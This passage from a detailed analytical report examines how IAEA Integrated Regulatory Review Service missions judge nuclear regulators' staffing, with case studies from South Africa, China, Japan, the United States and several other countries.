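| 2 | International cooperation | Little directly |
| 3 | Responsibilities and functions of the regulator | Whether the regulator employs enough qualified staff, and how it uses outside experts |
| 4 | The regulator's management system | Procedures for planning and managing the work |
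| 5–9 | Authorization, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, regulations and guides | How staff do the work in practice |
| 10 | Emergency preparedness and response | Whether the regulator can perform its emergency role |
| 11 | Links with nuclear security (optional) | Little directly |
| 12 | Countries starting nuclear power (optional) | Plans for developing the workforce |

Reviewers assess staffing mainly under Module 3.3 of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), where they check the regulator against Requirement 18. Under Module 1.10, they examine competence across the whole country. A footnote to Module 3.3 mentions SARCoN as an available tool, but a host doesn't have to use it. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) have since replaced these guidelines.

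In 2010, the United States chose a limited-scope mission that covered the regulation of operating power reactors but not research reactors, radiation sources, fuel factories, waste, transport or decommissioning. The NRC thought a full-scope mission would be too burdensome, its executive director told the commissioners in a 2024 paper, SECY-24-0076 (Gavrilas (2024), in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*).

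A host's choice of scope is limited. While preparing the 2024 paper, the NRC's staff considered a mission devoted to new technologies, such as small reactors and advanced fuels. The IAEA's staff replied that they could not support one. The service reviews types of facility and activity, and the IAEA's standards do not single out new technologies. Some of these subjects could still come up in the policy discussions, which do not have to be based on a standard.

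### The self-assessment

Before the visit, the host compares its system with the IAEA's standards. The IAEA provides a method and software for this called SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety), launched in 2013 according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unlike SARCoN, which deals only with staff competence, SARIS also covers laws, institutions and procedures.

A national team answers questions for each module and attaches evidence, such as laws, plans and procedures. It then analyses the answers, identifies strengths and weaknesses, and writes an initial action plan. This usually takes more than nine months. If the regulator is short of inspectors, the team should have recorded the shortage and proposed a remedy before the foreign reviewers arrive. A country preparing its first nuclear power programme uses a similar method called IRIS to assess its progress.

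Under the 2013 guidelines, the mission is meant to verify the host's self-assessment. This saves time, because two weeks is not long enough to study a national system from scratch. It also gives the host considerable influence over where the reviewers look. Reviewers may depart from the self-assessment when they think it necessary, but they can only look into an omission if they notice it.

The self-assessment is probably the most burdensome part of hosting. The IAEA has cut the number of questions by 75%, but Gavrilas still calls the process resource-intensive. The NRC's staff asked regulators in several countries that had recently hosted a second or later mission how it compared with their first. Nearly all said it had taken at least as much work. Several could not reuse their old answers, or had to rewrite much of them, because the questions, the IAEA's standards or their own national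 rules had changed. Some of these hosts may have used the longer set of questions, so future hosts could find it easier.

Two months before the mission, the host sends the IAEA its self-assessment, a summary of each module and other relevant documents, all in English. Each reviewer studies the part assigned to them. Under the 2013 guidelines, reviewers should report any significant issues in writing at least two weeks before the mission, so that the coordinator has time to add an interview or a site visit.

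The NRC's staff also proposed writing "issue papers" to explain how US rules achieve the same purpose as the IAEA's standards where the two differ. These would help reviewers who are used to another system. According to Gavrilas, they would also help the staff prepare a "focused and consistent message for interviews". A consistent message is less clearly good for the review, because reviewers often learn most when two people from the same organization give different answers.

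### Choosing and training the reviewers

A team usually has 12 to 21 members, depending on the review's scope and how complicated the host's system is. The leader is a senior regulator from another country. Most of the others also work for regulators, although the IAEA sometimes recruits from technical support organizations, according to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 2010 team in the United States had 20 experts from 14 countries. Jukka Laaksonen of Finland led it, with Kunihisa Soda of Japan as deputy leader, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2010).

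At least half the reviewers should have taken part in an earlier mission, as reviewers or hosts. Ideally, the IAEA would train the rest. In one course at its headquarters, 38 experts from 29 countries practised interviewing a host's staff, holding team meetings, formulating observations and drafting a report. There is also an online refresher course with a test after each part. The IAEA calls recruiting reviewers a "continuous challenge", because it needs many experienced people every year and their employers have to do without them while they prepare and travel.

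Nobody from the host country may join the team. The IAEA consults the host about the members to avoid conflicts of interest, and the host pays for their travel. A subtler conflict is harder to avoid. The host's staff may review a reviewer's own employer a few years later, which gives the reviewer a reason to soften her criticism. But a reviewer who has prepared her own regulator for a mission knows which weaknesses a host is likely to play down.

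### Two weeks on site

According to the IAEA, missions last 9 to 15 days. The US mission ran from 17 to 29 October 2010. The team worked mainly at the NRC's headquarters, but also visited one of its regional offices and two nuclear power stations, Limerick and Salem.

The day before the formal opening, the reviewers meet to compare their first impressions of the documents. They then gather evidence by reading more documents, interviewing people and watching the regulator's staff at work. The 2013 guidelines suggest that they observe management meetings, the planning of inspections, training sessions and emergency exercises. At a power station, they watch the regulator's inspectors and do not inspect the plant themselves. They also talk to the plant's managers, preferably without anyone from the regulator in the room.

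The team meets every evening to discuss the day's main observations. For example, one reviewer might hear that the regulator has no software specialist, while another finds that it has just approved a digital control system. Neither fact means much alone, but together they are a reason to ask who checked the software. Under the 2013 guidelines, the host's liaison officer should also attend. The officer can correct misunderstandings early, though reviewers may speak less freely in front of someone from the organization they are discussing.

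The reviewers write their parts of the report during the mission and agree on all the findings as a team. The host checks the draft for factual errors. At the exit meeting, the team leader presents the main results to the host's officials, who also receive the preliminary report.

### How reviewers reach a finding on staffing

A reviewer assigned to staffing starts with Requirement 18 and the regulator's human resources plan. She compares the plan with the current staff and asks how managers arrived at the numbers. In interviews, she can ask the head of inspection what happened to the work of people who left, or a recent recruit what training he had before his first inspection.

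Under the 2013 guidelines, reviewers should also use a site visit to learn about the regulator's staffing and the "knowledge, skills and abilities" of its inspectors. For example, a reviewer might see an inspector read the pump maintenance log competently but accept a vague answer about a change to the control software. The reviewer would then have a reason to ask at headquarters who normally covers software.

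Reviewers have to record each observation and its source, compare it with the standards, and cite the clause that is the basis for the finding. A recommendation should name the body responsible for acting on it. The next table shows these steps for an imaginary regulator.

| Step | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Observation | The human resources plan calls for 80 staff, and 52 are in post. The head of inspection said that the regulator had postponed 14 of last year's 60 inspections because it had too few inspectors. |
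| Conclusion | The regulator has fewer staff than its own plan requires, and the shortage affects its inspections. |
| Basis | GSR Part 1, Requirement 18, on employing enough qualified and competent staff |
| Finding | Recommendation: the regulatory body should recruit and train enough staff to carry out its inspection programme. |

The written basis protects the host from a reviewer who simply prefers how their own country does things. It also requires the team to find out who can solve the problem. If only the government can, the team should address the recommendation to the government under Requirement 3.

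This method is better at finding staff shortages than lack of ability. Reviewers do not test anyone, and under the 2013 guidelines one visit to each broad category of facility is sufficient. The host's inspectors also know that foreign colleagues are watching, and a sensible regulator will avoid sending its weakest. A team of 20 working for 13 days, as in the United States, has 260 reviewer-days. The 2013 guidelines divide the ten core modules into 37 subsections, so an equal split would leave about seven reviewer-days for each, including meetings, travel and writing. That is enough time to check whether a regulator has a credible staffing plan and is following it, but not whether several hundred people are good at their jobs.

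### Grades of finding

The IAEA now uses four terms for what reviewers report:

- A **recommendation** concerns a matter of direct relevance to safety under the IAEA's Safety Requirements. Reviewers make one when something the requirements call for is missing, incomplete or inadequately implemented. The wording is that the responsible body "should" do something.
- A **suggestion** concerns something that is not essential for meeting the requirements but could make regulation more effective. The wording is that the body "should consider" doing something. A suggestion also needs a documented basis, often in a Safety Guide.
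- A **good practice** is an arrangement or performance that is outstanding and superior to what reviewers generally see elsewhere, so that other countries might copy it. Merely meeting the requirements is not enough.
- A **good performance** is something notable that does not fully meet the criteria for a good practice.

The word "should" is stronger in a mission report than in the standards, where it only marks advice. A recommendation in such a report means that a requirement has not been fully met, so "the government should provide more staff" is a serious criticism.

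The 2010 mission to the United States produced 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices. Both recommendations concerned the NRC's management system, not the number or competence of its staff. The first was that the NRC describe its main and supporting processes, to confirm and document that they formed an integrated system. The second was that it map those processes so that managers could periodically review how well the system worked as a whole.

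The NRC's results don't show that it was better than a regulator with 20 recommendations, and the 2013 guidelines expressly warn against comparing regulators by their number of findings. The US mission left out most uses of radiation apart from power reactors, so it had far fewer chances to find problems than a full-scope mission would have had. The 25 good practices are also hard to compare with recent results, because the 2013 guidelines had no separate category for good performance. Some of the 25 might receive that lesser grade today. The 2026 team in Jordan used it, noting seven good performances and four areas for improvement.

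### The report and the follow-up mission

After the mission, the host has a few weeks to correct factual errors. The IAEA aims to complete the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments, and the findings usually don't change. Jordan's government, for instance, can expect its report about three months after the mission.

Publication depends on the host's consent. Under the 2013 guidelines, the IAEA would publish a report 90 days after sending it to the host unless the host asked it not to. On its current web page, the IAEA says only that it encourages countries to publish. Both US reports are public. A government that receives an embarrassing report can keep it confidential, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture of the world's regulators.

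The host then updates its action plan and normally invites a follow-up mission two to four years after the first. A smaller team checks each recommendation and suggestion and marks it open, closed, or closed "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". The last of these means that the work is unfinished but the reviewers believe the host will complete it. A staffing recommendation might get this result if the government has approved 28 new posts but the regulator has filled only ten.

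Five experts carried out the US follow-up in 2014. They closed one of the two recommendations and 19 of the 20 suggestions, and added one new suggestion and one new good practice. They also paid special attention to the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident. In April 2016, the United States sent the IAEA what Gavrilas describes as the final update on the two missions. The remaining recommendation, on process maps, was not completed until June 2018, more than seven years after the original visit, and no further mission checked the work.

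### Why countries invite missions

The EU's amended nuclear safety directive of 2014 obliges member states to arrange an international peer review of their regulatory system at least once every ten years, whether or not they have nuclear power plants. The directive allows other reviews, but NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* describes the IRRS as the "preferred choice" of EU states. The EU has helped fund the service since 2011. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Lithuania, which is decommissioning its only nuclear power station, hosted missions in 2016 and 2020 and has since hosted a third, with a 12-member team that stayed for 12 days.

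A separate EU directive requires peer reviews of how countries manage radioactive waste, for which the IAEA offers a service called ARTEMIS. The IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight* reports that a Slovak official at the 2023 meeting called hosting both IRRS and ARTEMIS missions every ten years "a challenge". Seven EU countries had recently held the two missions back to back. Workshop participants also asked the IAEA to narrow the scope of later missions for countries that had already completed two full cycles. These missions would concentrate on gaps identified by a prior analysis. This would save work, but staffing should probably be reviewed every time, because half the specialists may have retired since a review ten years earlier, even if the law has not changed.

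Outside the EU, missions are voluntary, and governments invite them mostly for improvement and reputation. The review meetings of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which are separate from the IRRS, add some pressure because the parties can ask why a country has not invited a mission. The parties also question one another's national reports at these meetings, but they do not visit the regulators or watch their inspectors.

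The United States expected such questions, and in July 2022 the NRC's commissioners decided how its staff should answer them at the next review meeting. The staff were to praise IRRS missions and say they intended to complete a self-assessment within two years, after which the commissioners would decide about a mission. In the same decision, the commissioners ordered the staff to carry out the self-assessment. In June 2023, however, the staff told the commissioners they would evaluate the options for hosting a mission. The resulting paper, SECY-24-0076, appeared in September 2024 and scheduled the self-assessment for 2028.

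### The US decision to wait

The staff compared a full-scope mission, two versions of a reactor mission, a mission on radioactive materials, and no mission. They recommended the materials mission, which would cover subjects such as waste, transport, decommissioning and the use of radioactive sources in medicine. No earlier mission had reviewed these parts of the US system. Under the staff's schedule, the United States would request the mission in 2027 and host it in 2029.

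The NRC marked its resource estimates as sensitive internal information, so the amount of work this would take is not public. According to the paper, the self-assessment and interviews need experienced people, many of whom were already busy with a growing number of applications. The staff warned that diverting them to a reactor mission in the next few years could be an "unacceptable risk" to the agency's reputation. They advised postponing any mission that included reactors until the early 2030s.

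The drawback of a materials mission is that many US states would have to take part, because they regulate certain radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. In April 2024 the board of the organization that represents these states said a mission would place an undue burden on them. It advised against hosting one but promised to support whatever the NRC decided. To reduce the burden, the NRC's staff could draft the self-assessment answers and ask the states only to check them.

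The commissioners disagreed about the scope at first. In February 2025, Hanson (2025) voted for a full-scope mission in 2030, arguing that an outside evaluation would be especially useful while the NRC's rules and workload were changing. He added that European countries typically host full-scope missions every ten years and that China was about to host its second. His vote is not in the final tally. *Commission Voting Record* (Safford, 2025) lists only three commissioners, all of whom approved the materials mission that September.

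The chairman, Wright (2025), wanted to wait three years so that the NRC could first make the changes required by the ADVANCE Act and a presidential order. Marzano agreed but said that a review of the reactor programme would be important later. Crowell (2025) had long supported a full-scope mission but was now concerned that the NRC did not have "adequate budget and staffing resources" for one.

There is a good argument for waiting, since a review of procedures that the NRC was about to replace would soon be out of date. Crowell's concern is more troubling, because a regulator with too few experienced people to host a mission is also one whose staffing foreign reviewers ought to examine, especially when it has recently lost as many people as the NRC has.

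The decision became official on 18 November 2025. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the staff should send the request to the IAEA three years later, in November 2028. If the later steps take as long as the staff estimated, the mission will take place in about 2030, two decades after the first. The staff also have to keep considering when a reactor mission might be appropriate, with no deadline. Any mission has to cover the core modules, so the reviewers should still ask whether the NRC has enough qualified people. However, they will watch inspectors who oversee radioactive materials rather than power reactors.

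## What missions have found about staffing

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many IRRS missions criticize a regulator's staffing, although the IAEA has long had the material for one. According to its *IRRS Worldwide*, the agency carried out more than 80 missions and follow-ups between 2006 and 2016 and was compiling their findings. *Sharing Lessons Learned from Peer Review Services to Enhance Nuclear Safety*, also from the IAEA, reports that by November 2018, two months after the 100th mission, the agency had developed a database to identify common themes. It now publishes some of these themes, but not how often each one occurs.

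The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) covers the four missions and three follow-ups of 2024. It names long-term human resource planning as one of four areas in which regulators had difficulty. The others were coordination between authorities, management systems, and rules on the radiation doses of workers and patients. The IAEA doesn't say how many of the seven visits found problems with planning. The review also says that many regulators struggle to train replacements for staff who leave, especially those who retire.

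According to the same review, 88 of the 112 countries with a published profile in an IAEA database on radiation safety had a regulatory infrastructure that was at least "satisfactory" by the agency's standards. The rating covers the whole infrastructure, so some of the other 24 may have enough staff but poor regulations.

A count of findings would also be hard to interpret, because one shortage can breach several requirements. In South Africa, one understaffed office led to four recommendations. Counting the missions with at least one staffing finding would be better. Individual reports are more useful for seeing what reviewers accept as evidence of a shortage and whom they expect to correct it.

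### South Africa's two regulators

In December 2016, 23 foreign experts and three IAEA staff spent 11 days reviewing two South African regulators. The National Nuclear Regulator (NNR) oversees the Koeberg nuclear power station, a research reactor and other nuclear facilities. The Directorate Radiation Control, a unit of the Department of Health, oversees X-ray machines and the radioactive sources that hospitals, companies and farms use. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Report to the Republic of South Africa* (2016) is public, so readers can trace each finding to its evidence.

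The NNR grew from 83 staff in 2012 to 121 in 2016. It paid competitively, lost few people, and could usually fill a post within two months of advertising it. It also paid for students to study science and engineering and took on recent graduates as interns, which the reviewers called a good practice. The team leader, Victor McCree of the US NRC, called the NNR "a very strong regulator" at a press conference, according to Engineering News' *IAEA says SA nuclear regulator effective, but warns on control gaps*.

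The radiation directorate was much worse off. It had 12 technical staff in its inspectorate for the whole country, and six more in the two sections for X-ray equipment and radioactive materials. It had not filled all its posts since 2005, and it told the reviewers that it could not do its job even with every post filled. Recruitment took one to two years and could begin only after a post fell vacant, so experienced people retired before they could teach their successors. The directorate had no human resources plan or technical training programme.

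Much of the difference comes from funding. The NNR got about 80% of its income from annual fees paid by the companies it regulated. The law also allowed the health minister to set fees for the directorate's work, but no regulation was in force to collect them. The directorate therefore depended on the health budget, which officials drew up without assessing what the directorate needed.

The mission made six findings on the staff and resources of the two bodies:

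| Finding | Grade | Who should act | Basis in GSR Part 1 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish an independent regulator of radiation sources with adequate resources | Recommendation | Government | Requirements 3 and 4 | The directorate's own account, interviews with its staff and licensees |
| Employ enough qualified and competent staff | Recommendation | Department of Health | Requirement 18 | The directorate's own account, IAEA missions in 2010, 2013 and 2014 |
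| Adopt a human resources plan and recruit more effectively | Recommendation | Department of Health | Paragraph 4.12 | No plan, and recruitment that took one to two years |
| Develop a training programme for regulatory staff | Recommendation | Department of Health | Paragraph 4.13 | No programme, and inspectors who needed more expertise in medical physics |
| Consider a comprehensive formal training programme | Suggestion | NNR | Paragraphs 2.35 and 4.13 | Training modules, but no formal programme or time set aside |
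| Consider procedures to ensure that staff are impartial | Suggestion | NNR | Paragraphs 2.10 and 4.8 | Most Koeberg inspectors had previously worked for the plant's operator |

None of the six gives a number of staff. The second recommendation repeats Requirement 18 almost word for word, so the department still had to work out how many people would be "sufficient". The directorate had no staffing plan, so the reviewers could not compare its staff with one.

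Instead, the reviewers relied heavily on what the directorate told them. They partly confirmed its account in interviews, including some with licensees, and three earlier missions had reached the same conclusion. Without that support, the account would be weak evidence, since an office that wants more money has a reason to agree that it is short of people. During an inspection they observed, the reviewers also found that the directorate's register still listed a radioactive source that had left the site almost six months earlier. An overstretched office might well make such a mistake, though the reviewers treated it as a record-keeping problem.

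The regulators had already identified four of the six problems themselves. The report does not credit them with identifying the other two, which were the inspectors' need for more medical physics and the NNR's hiring of former Koeberg workers to inspect the plant without a cooling-off period. These two are probably the best examples of what the visitors added. The NNR's managers may have thought the hiring normal, because few other people in the country knew a power reactor so well.

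The grades also depended on the reviewers' judgement. Paragraph 4.13 requires a specific training programme, and neither regulator had a formal one. The health department received a recommendation, while the NNR received only a suggestion, presumably because it had identified its training needs and written many of the courses. According to the IAEA's *Review and assessment for research reactors*, the NNR had also made progress in developing its staff's competence with the help of SARCoN. Under the IAEA's definition, an incomplete arrangement is enough for a recommendation, so a stricter team could have called the NNR's programme incomplete and made one.

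The NNR also told the reviewers that it had too few experienced inspectors for Koeberg. The report's staffing chapter contains no finding on this, possibly because the NNR was already planning to redistribute its staff after assessing its own competence and resources.

The reviewers supported a proposal to merge the directorate with the NNR and urged South Africa to speed it up. The NNR's chief executive, Mzubanzi Bismark Tyobeka, told Engineering News that the health department had conceded it had serious capacity problems and would prefer the NNR to take over. A merger would let them share specialists and might give the directorate's work a higher priority, but it would not by itself pay for another inspector. The reviewers' criticism was that the directorate could not do all its work. McCree said the team had found no incidents or trend to suggest a threat to public safety.

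### China's growing programme

When a 24-member team reviewed China's nuclear regulation in July 2025, the country had 59 power reactors in operation, 32 under construction and 21 more planned. The number in operation had risen 84% from 32 at the previous visit, a follow-up mission in 2016. Completing the reactors under construction would bring it to 91 if none closed.

During the 12-day visit, the reviewers and their hosts discussed two policy issues: the staff shortage that this growth had caused and the effect of AI on regulation (IAEA, 2025). The team leader, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, said the country would have to recruit and train "a significant number" of regulatory staff in the coming years. Neither Foy nor the IAEA said how many, and the announcement does not give the regulator's current headcount.

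Staffing is also missing from the recommendations and suggestions that the IAEA listed, which concern emergency protection strategies, inspection plans, safety culture and updating rules. The announcement therefore gives no grade or clause for the shortage, although the IAEA mentioned the importance of staffing near the top.

The list may leave out staffing because it is only a selection, and the full report, which China's government said it would publish, may contain a finding on staff. Or the reviewers may have thought the regulator had enough people for its present work but would not have enough in future. This would fit the praise from Karine Herviou, an IAEA deputy director general, for the government's "unequivocal support", including with people and money. An expected shortage is hard to describe as a breach of Requirement 18, which ties staff numbers to the facilities a regulator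 has to oversee. Paragraph 4.11, on the human resources plan, would be a better basis for a warning about future staffing.

A policy discussion suits such a problem because it doesn't have to be based on a standard, and it lets a host talk frankly about a shortage without necessarily receiving a recommendation. But reviewers can still make one. In South Africa, they made recommendations on independence, which the regulators themselves had proposed as a policy issue.

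The team praised the Chinese regulator's AI-based tools as a good practice, saying they made its decisions, safety oversight and knowledge management much more efficient. Such tools could ease the shortage by reducing the hours each task takes. If oversight work grew in proportion to the number of running reactors, from 59 to 91, the same staff could keep up only by spending 35% fewer hours on each reactor. The IAEA has published no estimate of how much time the tools save. Even if they save a lot, the regulator would still need people who can tell when the software's answer is wrong.

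### The IAEA's own regulator

The IAEA uses radiation in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and a regulator within its own staff oversees this work. In autumn 2024 this regulator became the first outside a national government to receive an IRRS mission, according to the IAEA and World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). Ten foreign experts and two IAEA staff reviewed it over ten days. IRRS teams usually exclude people from the host, but this rule was hard to apply because the IAEA runs the IRRS.

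The reviewers concluded that the regulatory programme was well established, but they called on the IAEA to "initiate a review of resourcing" to ensure the regulator had enough people and money to do its work sustainably. The review was to cover the resources for improving the rules and the competence of the regulator's staff.

The announcement doesn't say whether each finding is a recommendation or a suggestion, or which IAEA requirement it is based on. Two of the four findings for the agency begin with "consider", the IAEA's usual wording for a suggestion. The finding on resourcing does not, so it is probably a recommendation. It would most naturally be based on Requirement 3, which covers the government's duty to provide resources. The IAEA published separate findings for the regulator, on matters such as its procedures and inspection plan, so the reviewers treated the agency's management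 much as they would a government and expected it to handle the funding.

This finding is milder than those in South Africa. The reviewers said publicly only that the agency should find out whether its regulator had enough staff. Ten experts on a short visit could reasonably leave that calculation to the agency, which knows the work. But the agency could complete the review, decide that the regulator had enough staff, and hire nobody. The finding also suggests that the IAEA had not recently worked out what its own regulator needed, though it expects its member states to do so for theirs.

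### Kenya and Hungary in 2025

Kenya hosted a ten-day mission in October 2025 while it was preparing to build its first nuclear power plant (Oloo, 2025, *Peer review begins amid push for UHC and nuclear programme*). The reviewers called for "sufficient resources" to regulate all facilities and activities that use radiation sources, according to World Nuclear News' *Kenya shows strong commitment to nuclear and radiation safety*. The article lists recommendations and suggestions together, without citing the clauses behind them. The call for resources was probably a recommendation, because GSR Part 1 directly requires that resources be provided. The article gives no staff numbers and no evidence for the shortfall.

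The finding concerned radiation sources already in use, not the future power plant. A regulator that lacks the resources to oversee hospitals and factories will struggle even more when it also needs specialists in reactor safety. The IAEA notes that some countries planning their first plant invite an IRRS mission only in Phase 3, when they are about to license and build it. If reviewers find a gap then, it is too late to close it through training. The agency therefore offers a separate mission during Phase 2.

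Hungary received a gentler message. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hungary's nuclear regulator praised*, the reviewers noted that the regulator's resources had increased gradually as the nuclear industry grew, and they stressed the importance of continued government support with both money and staff. Again there was no figure, and the magazine does not describe this as a recommendation. It reads more like a warning to the finance ministry not to stop that support.

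Two slightly earlier missions were more direct. One of them reviewed Belgium in 2023. *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA* (World Nuclear News, 2023) reported that the reviewers noted the need to secure enough money and competence for the regulator. According to NucNet, they wanted the government to decide on nuclear policy and funding in time for the regulator to fulfil its mandate "under any circumstances". A regulator cannot easily plan its workforce if it doesn't know whether the country's reactors will close or keep running.

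In Sweden, a mission in November 2022 found staff shortages in key regulatory functions, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *CNS 2026 country review report for Sweden*. The related recommendation was for a national competence strategy. At least part of the solution is therefore outside the regulator's control, because Requirement 11 makes the government responsible for building competence across the country. If a country trains too few reactor engineers, a regulator that raises salaries to hire them from a power company only moves the shortage to that company.

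### Jordan in November 2026

The reviewers who visited Jordan in November 2026 announced four areas for improvement, none of which mentions staff. They wanted the regulator to develop its management system further, make its core functions more consistent and effective, strengthen some of its safety requirements, and modernize its records. World Nuclear News also listed seven good performances, including radon mapping and teaching children about radiation, and none of them mentions staffing.

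Staffing was a prominent concern at the first mission. The IAEA (2014) reported that Jordan's regulator was fairly new and had a high workload while it was still trying to recruit, train and keep competent people. A later follow-up team found that Jordan had completed or made considerable progress on all the findings, according to the IAEA. Staffing may therefore be absent from the new list because the regulator now has enough people.

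But the announcement is not good evidence of that. China's list of recommendations also omitted staffing, even though the shortage there was serious enough for a policy discussion. A call for more consistent and effective regulation could reflect unclear procedures, inexperienced inspectors or both. If Jordan publishes the full report, it should settle the question in about February 2027. Japan, for comparison, received the report on its latest mission three months after the reviewers left, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The answer will matter more if Jordan builds the small modular reactors it is considering, because its regulator oversees only one research and training reactor.

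### Do reviewers judge the plan or the staff?

| Mission | What reviewers said about staff or resources | Planning or adequacy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2016 | One regulator had too few staff and no plan | Both | Government, health department and, on training, the NNR |
| Sweden, 2022 | Key functions were short of staff | Adequacy, with a strategy as the remedy | Probably the government |
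| Belgium, 2023 | The regulator needed secure funding and competence | Future adequacy | Government |
| IAEA, 2024 | The agency should review its regulator's resources | Planning | The agency's management |
| China, 2025 | Staffing has to keep up with the reactor programme | Future adequacy | Not stated |
| Hungary, 2025 | Government support has to continue | Future adequacy | Government |
| Kenya, 2025 | The regulator needed sufficient resources | Adequacy | Not stated, probably the government |
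| Jordan, 2026 | Nothing in the announced results | Neither | Nobody |

Reviewers seem most willing to say that a regulator has too few people when the regulator says so itself, as in South Africa. In less obvious cases, they tend to ask for a plan, a review or continued support. For example, World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* reported that reviewers called on several authorities in Britain in 2019 to improve their human resource plans. The IAEA's analysis of the 2024 missions also refers to difficulties with planning, not to a lack of staff.

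This caution is understandable on a two-week visit with no staffing threshold to apply. But a regulator can satisfy a planning recommendation by writing a good document while its vacancies stay open.

A finding about staff planning can still be useful. In South Africa, the lack of a plan was one reason nobody could say how many more people the directorate needed. Once a regulator has calculated that number, its managers can show the shortfall to the finance ministry, and the next review team can check whether it has shrunk.

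No published result from these missions gives the number of staff a regulator should have. Even the count of current staff was uncertain in South Africa, where the reviewers gave the NNR's total as 121 in one place, but the figures for its departments add up to 132, perhaps because these include vacant posts. Without a target, a government can add two posts and declare the staff sufficient. Reviewers could avoid this without inventing a norm by quoting the regulator's own calculation of the staff it needs, if it has one, and saying whether they found it credible.

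### Do they address the regulator or the government?

Reviewers mostly direct a finding at whoever can act on it. Findings about money go to governments or, in the IAEA's case, to the agency's management, while findings about training, conflicts of interest and inspection plans go to regulators. South Africa's health department ran the radiation directorate and controlled its budget, but had to compete with other departments for public money. The reviewers therefore asked the department to employ more people and the government to provide for a regulator with adequate resources.

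However, reviewers spend most of a mission with the regulator's staff, and the ministry that has to provide the money may take little part. The finding that would most affect staffing may therefore go to the people who know least about the review.

The shortages also tend to occur where a regulator has to keep up with a changing nuclear programme, as in China, Hungary and Belgium, or where the work concerns radiation sources in places such as hospitals and factories, as in South Africa and Kenya. A country with a strong reactor regulator can still lack people to check its X-ray machines. In South Africa, the health department's representative told the reviewers that radiation safety had not been one of its priorities. Britain has also had trouble resourcing this work. According to the UK government, three of the four new recommendations from the country's 2024 follow-up concerned the resources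 of bodies that regulate radiological safety.

Very few of the published findings concern how well staff know their subject. The clearest is about medical physics in South Africa, where reviewers said inspectors had to catch up with new technology and new ways of measuring doses, but did not say how many inspectors lacked this knowledge. Most of the other findings are about staff numbers, money, plans or courses.

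## Whether a review changes a regulator's staffing

Japan and Britain have published enough mission reports to follow what the missions found about staffing over several years. Japan's record starts less than four years before the Fukushima accident, with a review of the regulator that then oversaw the country's power reactors.

### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. A support organization called JNES, which did some of the inspections, had about 460 more, and a commission that double-checked NISA's licensing work had about 110.

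The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) listed NISA's recruitment and training as a good practice that allowed it to "achieve and maintain high technical competence". The reviewers also saw weaknesses. Under a government rule, staff changed jobs every two or three years, and some spent parts of their careers elsewhere in the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear energy. The government wanted to cut administrative posts by 5% over five years. The reviewers recommended a workforce plan stating the minimum staff NISA needed, along with more training for inspectors in how companies ran their plants. They also suggested reconsidering how often staff, especially senior managers, changed jobs.

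After the meltdowns of March 2011, investigators blamed complacency about safety, poor crisis management skills, a failure to keep up with international standards, and collusion between regulators and the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review* (2016). Complacency and collusion are problems of attitude and independence, which a regulator can have even if its engineers are well trained. The IAEA counts attitudes as part of competence, but the 2007 team praised NISA's technical competence on the basis of its recruitment and training policies.

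The reviewers did record some signs of complacency. Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than those its plants were designed to withstand, on the view that preventive measures made the plants safe enough. In hindsight, the team seems to have misjudged the regulator's independence. It considered NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency it was attached to, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

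Japan was able to host an IAEA mission in 2007, leave one of its main criticisms unanswered and never invite a follow-up. Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) reports that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the next review team, said the 2007 mission had raised problems with inspections but Japan took no action. Nobody can show that a workforce plan and better training would have prevented the Fukushima accident.

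### Japan's new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in 2012, and 19 foreign experts reviewed it in January 2016. The NRA had already concluded in its self-assessment that it had too few qualified staff. The reviewers recommended that it develop its training, its evaluation of competence and its cooperation with research organizations. They also suggested a strategy for making the NRA a more attractive employer.

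Inspection was the other main problem. The law gave inspectors free access to a plant only during set inspection periods. NRA official Shuichi Kaneko told reporters that Japan's 150 inspectors received a two-week basic course, while the 1,000 in the United States trained for two years. On-site inspections averaged 168 hours a year at each Japanese plant and 2,000 at each American one.

In April 2016, within about a week of receiving the final report, the NRA announced that it would nearly double its inspection staff, eventually add at least 100 people, and seek changes to the law. Kaneko said that Japan would need at least 250 inspectors to match the American level. The staffing recommendation contained no number, so the NRA took its target from American practice.

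Reviewers returned in January 2020. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020) reports that parliament had changed the law in April 2017 to give inspectors free access at any time, and that new inspectors now had to complete a two-year training programme. NRA managers also gave oral exams to the staff who review safety cases and rated them basic, medium or high. This is a stricter check than the self-ratings that SARCoN starts with. The number of radiation inspectors had risen from 12 to 19, and the NRA had recruited five experts in human and organizational factors. The team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations from 2016 and 12 of the 13 suggestions, including both of those on staffing and competence.

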